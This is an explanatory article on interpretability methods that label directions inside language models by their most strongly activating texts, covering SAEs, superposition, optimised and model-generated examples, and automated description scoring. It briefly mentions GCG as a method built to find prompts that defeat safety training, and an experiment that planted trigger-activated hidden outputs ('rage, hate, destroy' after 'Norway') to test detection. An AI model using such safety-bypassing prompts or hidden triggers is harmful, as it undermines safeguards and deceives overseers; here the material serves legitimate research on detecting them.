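# Explaining latent directions in language models by their most strongly activating examples

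## Directions in a language model and the examples that activate them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it represents every word it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of those lists. For example, the further a list lies along a certain direction, the more likely it is that the text is in French or that it praises something. The directions don't come with labels, so researchers often label one by running a large collection of texts through the model, selecting the few that lie furthest along the direction, and looking for what they have in common. If all of them are about cooking, the researcher labels the direction "cooking".

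The method requires few resources and no prior theory of what the model should represent. Its main difficulty is that texts that share one property usually share several. For example, biographies that contain "she" are more likely than other biographies to contain the vocabulary of occupations in which many women work. A direction whose strongest examples look "female" may therefore respond to the pronoun, the occupation, or both.

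### From text to activation vectors

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to every token's vector: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the output of a feed-forward network (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

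$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the looked-up vector and $h_\ell$ is the token's activation vector at layer $\ell$. The token "nurse" starts from the same $h_0$ in every sentence. A few layers later, its vector in "she is a nurse" differs from its vector in "he is a nurse" because attention has added information from the words before it.

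Researchers who want one vector for a whole text can average its token vectors or use the vector of a single token. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) uses a single token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, places a special token at the start of each input, and the paper takes that token's final-layer vector, which has 768 numbers, as the sentence's activation vector.

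### Scoring texts along a direction

A latent direction is a vector, in the same space as the activation vectors, proposed to represent a concept. A text's projection score is the dot product of its activation vector with the direction, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The top-activating examples are the texts in a collection with the highest scores.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) and four invented biography sentences.

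| Text | Activation vector | Calculation | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse on a children's ward. | (3, 4) | 1.8 + 3.2 | 5.0 |
| She trained as a nurse and works in a hospice. | (4, 2) | 2.4 + 1.6 | 4.0 |
| He is a nurse on a children's ward. | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 | 2.2 |
| She is an engineer at a shipyard. | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |

The descriptions "about a woman" and "about nursing" both fit the top two texts perfectly, so those texts alone can't show how much the direction responds to each. In the lower rows, replacing "she" with "he" in the first sentence lowers the score by 2.8, while keeping "she" and changing the job lowers it by 4.6. This invented direction therefore responds to both, but more to the job.

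Because the direction in the example has length 1, the score is how far a text's activation vector extends along it. The score depends on the vector's length as well as its angle, so doubling the vector's length doubles the score. Some researchers therefore rescale all activation vectors to the same length first. In the BERT experiments, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences were generally the same with or without rescaling.

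### Where directions come from

Any vector with the right number of coordinates yields a ranking, so the choice of vector matters. The simplest choice is a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector. Reading the first coordinate is the same as taking the dot product with (1, 0). In the table above, this neuron gives scores of 3, 4, 1 and 2, which puts the three women above the man. The other neuron, (0, 1), gives 4, 2, 2 and −1, which puts the three nurses above the engineer. The direction (0.6, 0.8) combines the two. Units inside a feed-forward layer work similarly, but each takes the dot product of the layer's input with its own weight vector and replaces negative results with zero.

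Researchers can use probes to find directions for properties they have named in advance. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, such as vectors from biographies labelled by the subject's gender. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, and the weights form a direction. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used a supervised method of this kind to find the neurons most relevant to a linguistic property, then switched those neurons off to measure how much the model's performance fell. A probe can use any information that improves its predictions, so the weights of a gender probe may also reflect occupation where occupation helps to predict gender.

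A difference of means requires labelled texts but no classifier. The average activation vector of texts about men is subtracted from that of texts about women. If more of the women are nurses, the difference also partly reflects nursing. The best-known related method uses a single pair of words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on Google News articles. Word embeddings assign each word one vector regardless of context. They took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" as a gender direction and ranked occupations along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. A reader who saw only the list for the "she" end might well have labelled the direction "domestic and office work", even though it was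 computed from only two pronouns.

Matrix factorisation finds directions without using labels. The researcher stacks the activation vectors into a matrix, one row per text, and splits it into simpler factors. Singular value decomposition (SVD) yields perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average row, so it finds the directions along which the texts' activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) takes a matrix without negative entries and allows none in the factors, so it builds each row by adding parts that cannot cancel each other. A direction of large variation need not match a concept people have a word for. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, searched for grammatical properties in a small Google model, and directions computed from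 the model's gradients matched the grammar better than the PCA baseline did.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the $a_i$ at zero, usually through a penalty or a fixed cap. Each unit $i$ is an SAE latent (many papers call it a feature), with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $a_i$ for every token. The weights $w_i$ that compute the activation need not equal $d_i$, so ranking texts by $a_i$ and ranking them by their dot product with $d_i$ can give different lists. Researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues.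 SAEs learn from unlabelled text, so their thousands of latents come without descriptions, and people usually start describing them by looking at top-activating examples.

### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

Researchers study directions as well as individual neurons because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that people regard as unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

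One explanation is that a model's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons. Suppose that two concepts lie along (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), where each coordinate is one neuron's activation. The directions are perpendicular, so a dot product with either one separates the concepts, but the second neuron has an activation of 0.7 for both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such a neuron is polysemantic only because of the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes removes the mixture.

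A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may represent far more concepts than that. The directions then have to overlap, which is called superposition. This works when few concepts occur together. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three concepts in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only one concept is present, with strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and so recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and the result is the same as for a text with none of them.

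Directions can overlap, just as neurons can. If a gender direction and a nursing direction, each of length 1, have a dot product of 0.3, a text with nursing at strength 5 gains 1.5 on the gender direction even if it doesn't mention a woman. Sparse autoencoders are largely a response to this problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits work on superposition in toy networks with starting the effort to separate the overlapping directions.

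### Origins of the practice

The practice of explaining units by the examples that activate them most came from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the search for a unit's "preferred stimuli" back to that experiment. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, ran units of an image network over about 10 million image regions and displayed the highest-scoring ones. Some units responded to people or printed text, and others to dot patterns or reflections. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expressed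 the procedure as maximising a dot product. They reported that random directions produced image sets as coherent as those of single units, which weakens the case for taking coherence as proof of meaning. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) recounts how researchers later found units that tracked brackets, quotes and line lengths in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. For transformers, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 feed-forward units and gave graduate students the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average.

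### Three claims that a description can make

If a researcher labels a direction "women", the label may mean only that the ten texts that activate it most strongly all concern women. Reading those texts is enough to check this claim.

More often the label suggests that texts about women score high in general, including texts nobody has read, and that other texts do not. The list is weak evidence for this claim. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image unit activated by a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture alone cannot show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Poerner, Roth and Schütze, in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), found a language-model neuron whose strongest phrases in a text collection reflected only horse racing. When they constructed strongly activating phrases artificially, these also reflected motorbike racing, so "horse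 racing" was too narrow a label for the neuron, although it described the list accurately. The pattern can also change with the collection that the researcher searches.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the direction for something, such as choosing "her" over "his" as the next word. Each unit in a feed-forward layer has one vector that determines which inputs activate it and a separate vector that it contributes to the output. Geva and colleagues call these the unit's key and value. Top examples describe the key. To test whether the value matched, they compared the token it most favoured with the token that followed the unit's top example. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten of the model's 16 layers. From layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test is strict, because it requires an exact match among roughly 270,000 tokens, but the results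 give little reason to infer a unit's effect from the examples that activate it.

A unit can predict a property well without the model needing it. Radford and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), found one unit in a recurrent language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, while all 4,096 units together reached 92.88%. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that when other researchers later removed the unit, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. Other units may have carried the same information, so this does not prove that the network made no use of the unit. It does show that we can't conclude the network depends on a unit for sentiment just because the unit predicts sentiment. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept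 and to causally affect how the model expresses it, so a latent direction, as defined above, is only a candidate feature.

### Explicit gender markers and correlated vocabulary

For gender, the claim about activation depends on a distinction between two kinds of words. An explicit gender marker specifies gender by its meaning or form, such as "she", "Mr", "daughter", or a strongly gendered first name. Correlated vocabulary, such as many occupational terms, does not specify gender but occurs more often in texts by or about one gender. In the table of invented sentences, "she" is a marker, and "nurse" and "ward" are correlated vocabulary.

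The distinction follows Bolukbasi and colleagues, who separated words that are gender-specific by definition, such as "sister", from all others in their study of word embeddings. They left "businesswoman" out of their ranking of occupations because its spelling shows the gender. First names are harder to classify because they indicate gender by convention, and some do so only weakly.

It also matters whose gender a word states. "Husband" explicitly marks the gender of the husband, who may not be the subject of the article. Earlier research cited in the embedding study found the word significantly more often in Wikipedia articles about women, so it behaves like correlated vocabulary when used as evidence about the subject. A marker's frequency can also vary along more than one direction. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the frequency of "she" rose or fell steadily along 70 of the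 768 neurons.

Words that don't state a gender can still correlate with one. The embedding study also ranked occupations along the direction from "football" to "softball", and the occupations at the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the association with softball for receptionist, 35% for waitress, 29% for registered nurse, 20% for bookkeeper, and almost none for pitcher, which is a position in softball. How much the direction reflected gender rather than sport therefore differed from one occupation to the next.

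## How the examples are found or generated

The top-activating examples for a direction can depend on which corpus researchers search, how they cut it into passages and how they score each passage. For a gender direction, these choices can determine whether "she" or occupational terms dominate the list. Researchers can also generate texts that activate the direction instead of searching for them. Generated texts often activate it more strongly but tend to be less varied.

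### Searching a corpus

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for SAE latents that follows the usual steps. They took 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2 and split them into 256-token sequences, each starting with a special beginning-of-text token. They ran the model and the SAE on every sequence and recorded each latent's activation on each token. For Google's Gemma models, they discarded activations on the special token because the SAEs had not been trained on it. For each latent, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens and gave them to an explainer, with the active tokens highlighted and their activations listed after each passage.

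To find top-activating examples, a researcher sorts the passages by projection score and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. This procedure does not specify which texts are in the corpus, how long they are, or how to assign a single score to a text of many tokens.

The corpus matters most for latents that rarely activate. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the latents never activated in the 10 million tokens. When they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%. The size of the corpus matters too. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, searched for passages whose activation vectors pointed the same way as a given target. The average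 cosine of the best passage rose from 0.50 with 1.25 million tokens to 0.57 with 10 million, a gain of about 0.025 per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. A larger corpus may therefore contain better examples than those at the top of the current list.

Passage length affects which latents activate and how much context the reader gets. In Paulo and colleagues' sample, only 5% of the Gemma latents failed to activate when passages were 1,024 tokens long instead of 256, presumably because some latents need a long context. Cropping a passage for the reader can remove the text that explains the activation. Suppose a biography begins with "she" and the latent activates most strongly 80 words later, in "joined the hospital's surgical unit". Attention may have carried the gender information forward to that token, but a reader who is shown 32 tokens would see the hospital and not the "she". To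 avoid this problem in their training examples, De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran the model again on each cropped passage and kept it only if the latent still activated.

A list of top examples can fill up with repeats of the same passage. De Schamphelaere and colleagues started a new 64-token window every 16 tokens, so one strongly activating token could appear in four windows. Web text also contains many copies of the same page. The researchers therefore took at most one window per document when they collected examples for writing descriptions.

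The last step is to mark the active tokens, which requires a threshold. Paulo and colleagues' software marks tokens that reach 30% of the passage's highest activation, whereas De Schamphelaere and colleagues marked every token above the SAE's own activation threshold. In "she is a nurse", the choice of threshold can affect whether the explainer sees only "nurse" highlighted or another word as well. The survey also describes a variant that removes words from the passages and keeps the shortened versions that score highest, which strips out words that contribute little.

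### From token scores to text scores

To rank whole texts, a researcher has to combine the token scores, and the method of combining them affects which texts rank highest. In an invented example, a latent responds strongly to "actress", moderately to female pronouns and weakly to nursing terms.

| Biography | Active tokens | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 tokens | "actress" at 8 | **8** | 8 | 0.20 |
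| B, 200 tokens | 30 nursing terms at 1 each | 1 | **30** | 0.15 |
| C, 20 tokens | 5 pronouns at 2 each | 2 | 10 | **0.50** |

The maximum puts the explicit marker first, the sum puts the long text about nursing first, and the mean puts the short text full of pronouns first. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) uses the sum to represent earnings call transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens, because the aim is to capture how much of each latent is present in the whole document. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also pools each latent over a document's tokens, then reduces the result to a yes-or-no label for whether the document contains the concept.

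For an ordinary latent direction, averaging the activation vectors before taking the dot product gives the same result as averaging the token scores. This doesn't hold for SAE latents, because the ReLU acts on each token before the average. A researcher who stores only one vector per text also loses the token scores, and so can't highlight the tokens that scored highest. Deleting words one at a time and rescoring the text after each deletion can recover some of that information.

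Ranking by cosine instead of dot product can also change the order. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only the angle between them. Among the four invented sentences from the previous section, scored along (0.6, 0.8), "He is a nurse on a children's ward" came third by dot product, with 2.2, behind "She trained as a nurse and works in a hospice", with 4.0. By cosine it comes second, with 0.98 against 0.89, because its vector, though short, points almost exactly along the direction. The top two sentences are then about a woman and a man who both nurse on a children's ward, so few readers would label the direction "women".

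Some researchers also subtract the corpus average from the activation vectors, since the vectors at a given layer share a large component. This shifts every dot product with a fixed direction by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a ranking by dot product, but it can change a ranking by cosine similarity.

### Both ends of a direction

A direction from SVD or PCA has two ends, and the method doesn't determine which of them is the top. SVD writes a matrix of activation vectors as a sum of terms $\sigma\, u v^\top$, where $v$ is a direction, $u$ contains one number per text and $\sigma$ is a weight. Since

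$$(-u)(-v)^\top = u v^\top,$$

the software can return $v$ or $-v$, and both are equally valid. If it returns $-v$, the ranking is reversed and the texts that were at the bottom become the top-activating examples.

Reading only the texts at one end of a direction can hide what the direction contrasts. In PCA, the researcher first subtracts the average, so some texts score above zero and others below. After this subtraction, the four invented sentences score 2.1, 1.1, −0.7 and −2.5 along (0.6, 0.8). The two highest-scoring sentences are about women who are nurses and the lowest is about a woman who is an engineer, which suggests that the direction separates occupations at least as much as genders.

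In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided a model's activation space into regions and looked for directions of variation within each one. For each direction, they collected the 12 contexts with the highest values and the 12 with the lowest, and labelled the two groups separately. They found both ends interpretable.

SAE latents and NMF components have only one end to read, because their activations can't be negative. The researcher chooses the sign of a difference of means, for example women minus men, but the lower end is still worth reading. Neurons in many recent models multiply two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions, so a single list of top activations is not enough.

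### Optimising a text token by token

Corpus search can only find texts that somebody has written. The alternative is to construct a text that activates the direction. Image researchers do this by adjusting pixels gradually, but text is made of discrete tokens, so methods for text have to swap whole tokens.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training, starts from a string of tokens, often a random one. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the activation, then tries a sample of promising swaps, keeps the best resulting string and repeats. The results are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

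$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \cdot \text{(average cross-entropy of } t\text{)},$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation of text $t$ and the cross-entropy is high when a language model finds the text surprising. EPO keeps several strings at once, each with a different $\lambda$, so the researcher can choose between stronger and more natural examples. With a single string and $\lambda = 0$, it is the same as GCG.

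Thompson and colleagues tried EPO on a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO found that the misspelling "exmaple" and doubled phrases such as "ie for example" also activated the neuron strongly, which a corpus search would be unlikely to show. For random directions, EPO found stronger examples than a search of 100 million tokens did, but when the researchers limited EPO to reasonably probable strings, the corpus examples were slightly stronger.

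The search also gets stuck easily. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting string, and the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest corpus activation. Their own method starts from strings that the model extends word by word, and keeps candidates in separate groups so that they don't all converge on the same solution. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 SAE latents. Human raters found GCG's strings easier to interpret when the activation was higher, but a fluency penalty made no notable difference. Fluency is still a goal in other work, such as *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that produce fluent text to activate a chosen latent.

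Cardoso and colleagues argue that generating examples can separate properties that occur together in a corpus. This would be useful for studying gender, for example. If a direction responds only to "she", an optimiser can find a string full of pronouns that mentions no occupation, even if every "she" in the corpus appears near a mention of a nurse. But a fluency penalty may undo part of this benefit, because the language model that scores fluency was trained on text with the same correlations.

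### Training a model to write the examples

GCG and EPO run a new search for every direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a language model to write activating text for any direction it is given. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), where a metamodel is a model trained to interpret another model. The metamodel starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B.

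The training objective is a cosine. For a direction $v$ and a generated text $x$, the score is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t\ \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation vector for token $t$ at layer 42. The text needs only one token whose vector points along $v$ to score well.

To give the metamodel a direction, De Schamphelaere and colleagues put a placeholder token in its prompt and add the direction to that token's vector after the second layer:

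$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector has the same length as the token's own vector $r$, so the direction is strong enough to have a noticeable effect without overwhelming everything else. The metamodel then writes a text, and the unmodified original model reads it, without the added vector, to produce the score.

The metamodel was trained in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, it learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions were activation vectors from web text, paired with the words that had produced them. The other half came from an SAE with 2 million latents and were paired with the passages that activated those latents most, which were found by searching a corpus.

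Earlier inversion methods, such as *InverseScope* (2025), also work back from activations to the inputs that could have produced them. The supervised stage trains the metamodel to reproduce existing passages, but other texts might activate a direction more strongly, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the cosine directly. In each of 300 steps, the metamodel generated eight texts for each of 2,048 directions, and training made the higher-scoring texts more likely. The reward counted only the last 16 tokens of each text and included a small length penalty. Neither stage needed human labels.

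### How the metamodel compares with corpus search

The metamodel does better at its training objective than corpus search, GCG or EPO. On 486 activation vectors from unseen documents, the best of eight generated texts reached an average cosine of 0.82 after centring, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in 10 million tokens. If corpus search kept gaining 0.025 with each doubling of the corpus, it would need about 10 billion tokens to match the metamodel, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't extrapolate that far. On a subset of the targets, GCG and EPO reached about 0.39 and 0.40, and took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as the metamodel needed to generate 64 texts.

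The metamodel was trained on English text, but it also beat corpus search in 12 of 21 other languages and technical domains, even when the search used a corpus from the same domain. It lost in seven, including Hindi, Thai and the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. For Lean and Isabelle, about a third of the target passages appeared word for word in the corpus, so the search could find a copy.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether the texts help to identify what a direction represents. They used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For each of 334 text concepts from the benchmark AxBench, they computed the vector as the difference between the mean activations on 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. A language model then read eight examples and chose the concept from ten options. It was right for 95.8% of the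 concepts with the metamodel's texts and 61.4% with corpus passages. With only one of the metamodel's texts, it was right for 93.7%.

The table also includes a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a model trained to describe an activation vector in words so that a second model can reconstruct the vector from the description.

| Test | Metamodel | Corpus search | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench text concepts identified | 95.8% | 61.4% | 92.8% |
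| Behaviours identified from trained steering vectors | 83.7% | 51.3% | 85.7% |
| Unstated topic of a short passage named | 28.4% | 8.8% | 48.0% |
| Unstated intermediate step of a question named | 50.0% | 31.5% | 81.5% |
| Held-out activating windows accepted by a description | 38% | 71% | 37% |

Corpus search does worse in every comparison except the last, which concerns SAE latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the metamodel on 512 latents from an SAE that they had not used in training. With eight texts per latent, it activated 89% of them, and for about 30% its best text activated the latent more strongly than any text in the corpus. Even with 64 texts per latent, 6.5% never activated. The failures were concentrated among rare latents, with eight texts activating 62% of the rarest quarter and at least 97% of each other quarter. In a larger sample, the metamodel failed on 38%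 of latents for templates and 25% of those for lists and tables, but on 1.6% of latents for topics.

Suitable texts exist for many of these latents. The latents that the metamodel missed in that larger sample activated a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens. Another language model, given 16 corpus passages for each latent, wrote new passages that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a latent activates. Further training on the failures raised the overall share of latents that the metamodel missed from 11.6% to 25.5%.

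### Why stronger examples can give narrower descriptions

For the last row of the table, an explainer wrote a description of each latent from 16 examples, and a scorer used the description to predict which unseen corpus windows would activate the latent. With descriptions based on generated texts, the scorer accepted 38% of the windows that did activate the latent and rejected 99% of the others, compared with 71% and 91% with descriptions based on corpus passages. The descriptions based on generated texts were accurate about part of what each latent responds to but missed the rest.

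The training objective helps explain this, because it rewards each text for coming as close as possible to the direction but doesn't reward the eight texts for differing from each other. If one kind of sentence scores highest, training encourages the metamodel to write it repeatedly. A corpus usually contains few such sentences, so a search has to fill the list with weaker and more varied ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured diversity by estimating the number of distinct texts among eight. The metamodel scored 2.2 and corpus search 2.9.

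For one latent, the strongest generated texts were all variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds", and the top one had an activation of 17.0, above the corpus maximum of 15.7. The explainer wrote from these texts that the latent responds to computational analyses that identify compounds. The corpus passages were about disease genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants, and the explainer wrote from them that the latent responds to reports of scientific discovery. This broader description predicted activations much better. The example was chosen to show corpus search at its best, and for another latent, which responds to "perpetuate", the generated texts gave the better description.

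The comparison partly favours corpus search, because the test windows also came from a corpus and the explainer was given almost twice as much corpus text as generated text. Choosing the most varied 16 of the metamodel's 64 texts only raised the acceptance rate to about 40%, so the whole set is probably narrow. For a direction that responds to "she", "Mrs" and nursing terms, a metamodel might write eight sentences about a nurse referred to as "she", which would give the explainer no evidence that "Mrs" alone also activates the direction.

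### What running the model can verify

Anyone with access to the original model can run a generated text through it and check how strongly the text activates the direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues present this as an advantage over written descriptions, which a person or another model has to judge. The check is useful, but it doesn't show which part of the text causes the activation. If "She is a nurse on a children's ward" has a cosine of 0.9 with a direction, we still don't know whether "she" or "nurse" is responsible.

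Some of the metamodel's failures on AxBench occurred because its texts shared the right property but the language model judging them picked a different one. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge picked a concept based on that content.

The active token also may not be the informative word. One question asked for the capital of the largest island nation without naming Indonesia. In seven of eight texts, the metamodel rewrote the question to include "Indonesia". But in every text, the cosine peaked at the final word, "at", and was near zero at "Indonesia".

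A text can be informative even when its cosine is low. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained adapters, small modifications that made the model produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each adapter adds a single direction to the model's activations. When the metamodel received these directions, 85% of its texts named one of the hidden words, compared with 2% of the passages from corpus search. Both figures are upper limits, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary and the researchers counted whichever sign worked better. The best generated texts had an average cosine of 0.066, about what a corpus search finds for a random direction, while the best corpus passages reached 0.088. A researcher who ranked the texts by cosine would therefore have chosen the corpus passages and missed the hidden words.

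## How examples become a description, and how the description is scored

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to read the examples for each one. Researchers therefore use language models as explainers, which write the descriptions, and as scorers, which test them. A description gets a higher score the better a scorer can use it to predict where the latent activates in other texts.

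### From marked examples to a description

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as software called Delphi. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 marked passages for a latent and describes the latent in a phrase or a sentence. They put the cost at $200 for a million latents. One description was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". It covers "she" and "daughter" but not "nurse", so a scorer can test whether the latent responds to explicit gender markers.

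A more capable explainer improves the descriptions only up to a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as a human's. As with the metamodel's texts, descriptions based on the strongest examples alone tend to be narrow, while those based on examples from the whole range of activations are sometimes too broad.

A useful score has to penalise both errors. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, illustrates them with a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every activation, but it also covers many texts that don't activate the latent. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is right wherever it applies but misses the activations after "won't".

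### Simulation

The first large test of automatic descriptions was on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 was also the scorer. It received the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token, which the researchers called simulating the neuron. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat a$:

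$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The sums run over every token $t$ of every text $s$, and the bars denote averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the scorer only has to get the relative pattern right.

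Suppose a latent has activations of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 2 on the five words of "She works as a nurse". A scorer given the description "female pronouns" might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the actual activations. Given the description "nursing", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.09. Both descriptions fit the sentence as a whole, but "female pronouns" scores higher because the predictions are compared with the activations token by token.

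Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Bills and colleagues also tried adjusting directions to make them easier to describe. They alternated between writing a description of a direction and changing the direction so that its activations matched the simulated ones more closely. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the adjusted directions.

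Neurons activate too rarely for random texts alone to be a good test, so the researchers usually scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Predictions can therefore earn credit for identifying which texts activate the neuron, even if they don't identify which words do. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how much for 400 of the neurons. Predicting a text's true average activation for every one of its tokens gave a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

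A correlation also doesn't directly measure what a neuron does in the model. Bills and colleagues tested this more strictly by replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. A score of 1 means the output didn't change, and 0 means it changed as much as it would if the neuron's average activation were used instead. Because this test took a lot of compute, they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined GPT-4's most confident descriptions and found high error rates and little or no causal effect.

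### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE latent is inactive on almost every token, so a description can mainly predict whether the latent is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a description and a text and decides whether the text activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

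In an invented example, a latent activates only on "she", "her" and "Mrs". An explainer given only the latent's strongest examples describes it as "women who are nurses". The table shows how a scorer would apply this description in detection.

| Text | Latent active? | Scorer's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse on a children's ward. | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Mrs Okafor trained as a nurse in Leeds. | Yes | Yes | Hit |
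| Her second novel won a prize. | Yes | No | Miss |
| She is an engineer at a shipyard. | Yes | No | Miss |
| Nurse Anna Bell ran the hospice. | No | Yes | False alarm |
| He is a nurse on a children's ward. | No | No | Correct rejection |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | No | No | Correct rejection |
| Boil the pasta for ten minutes. | No | No | Correct rejection |

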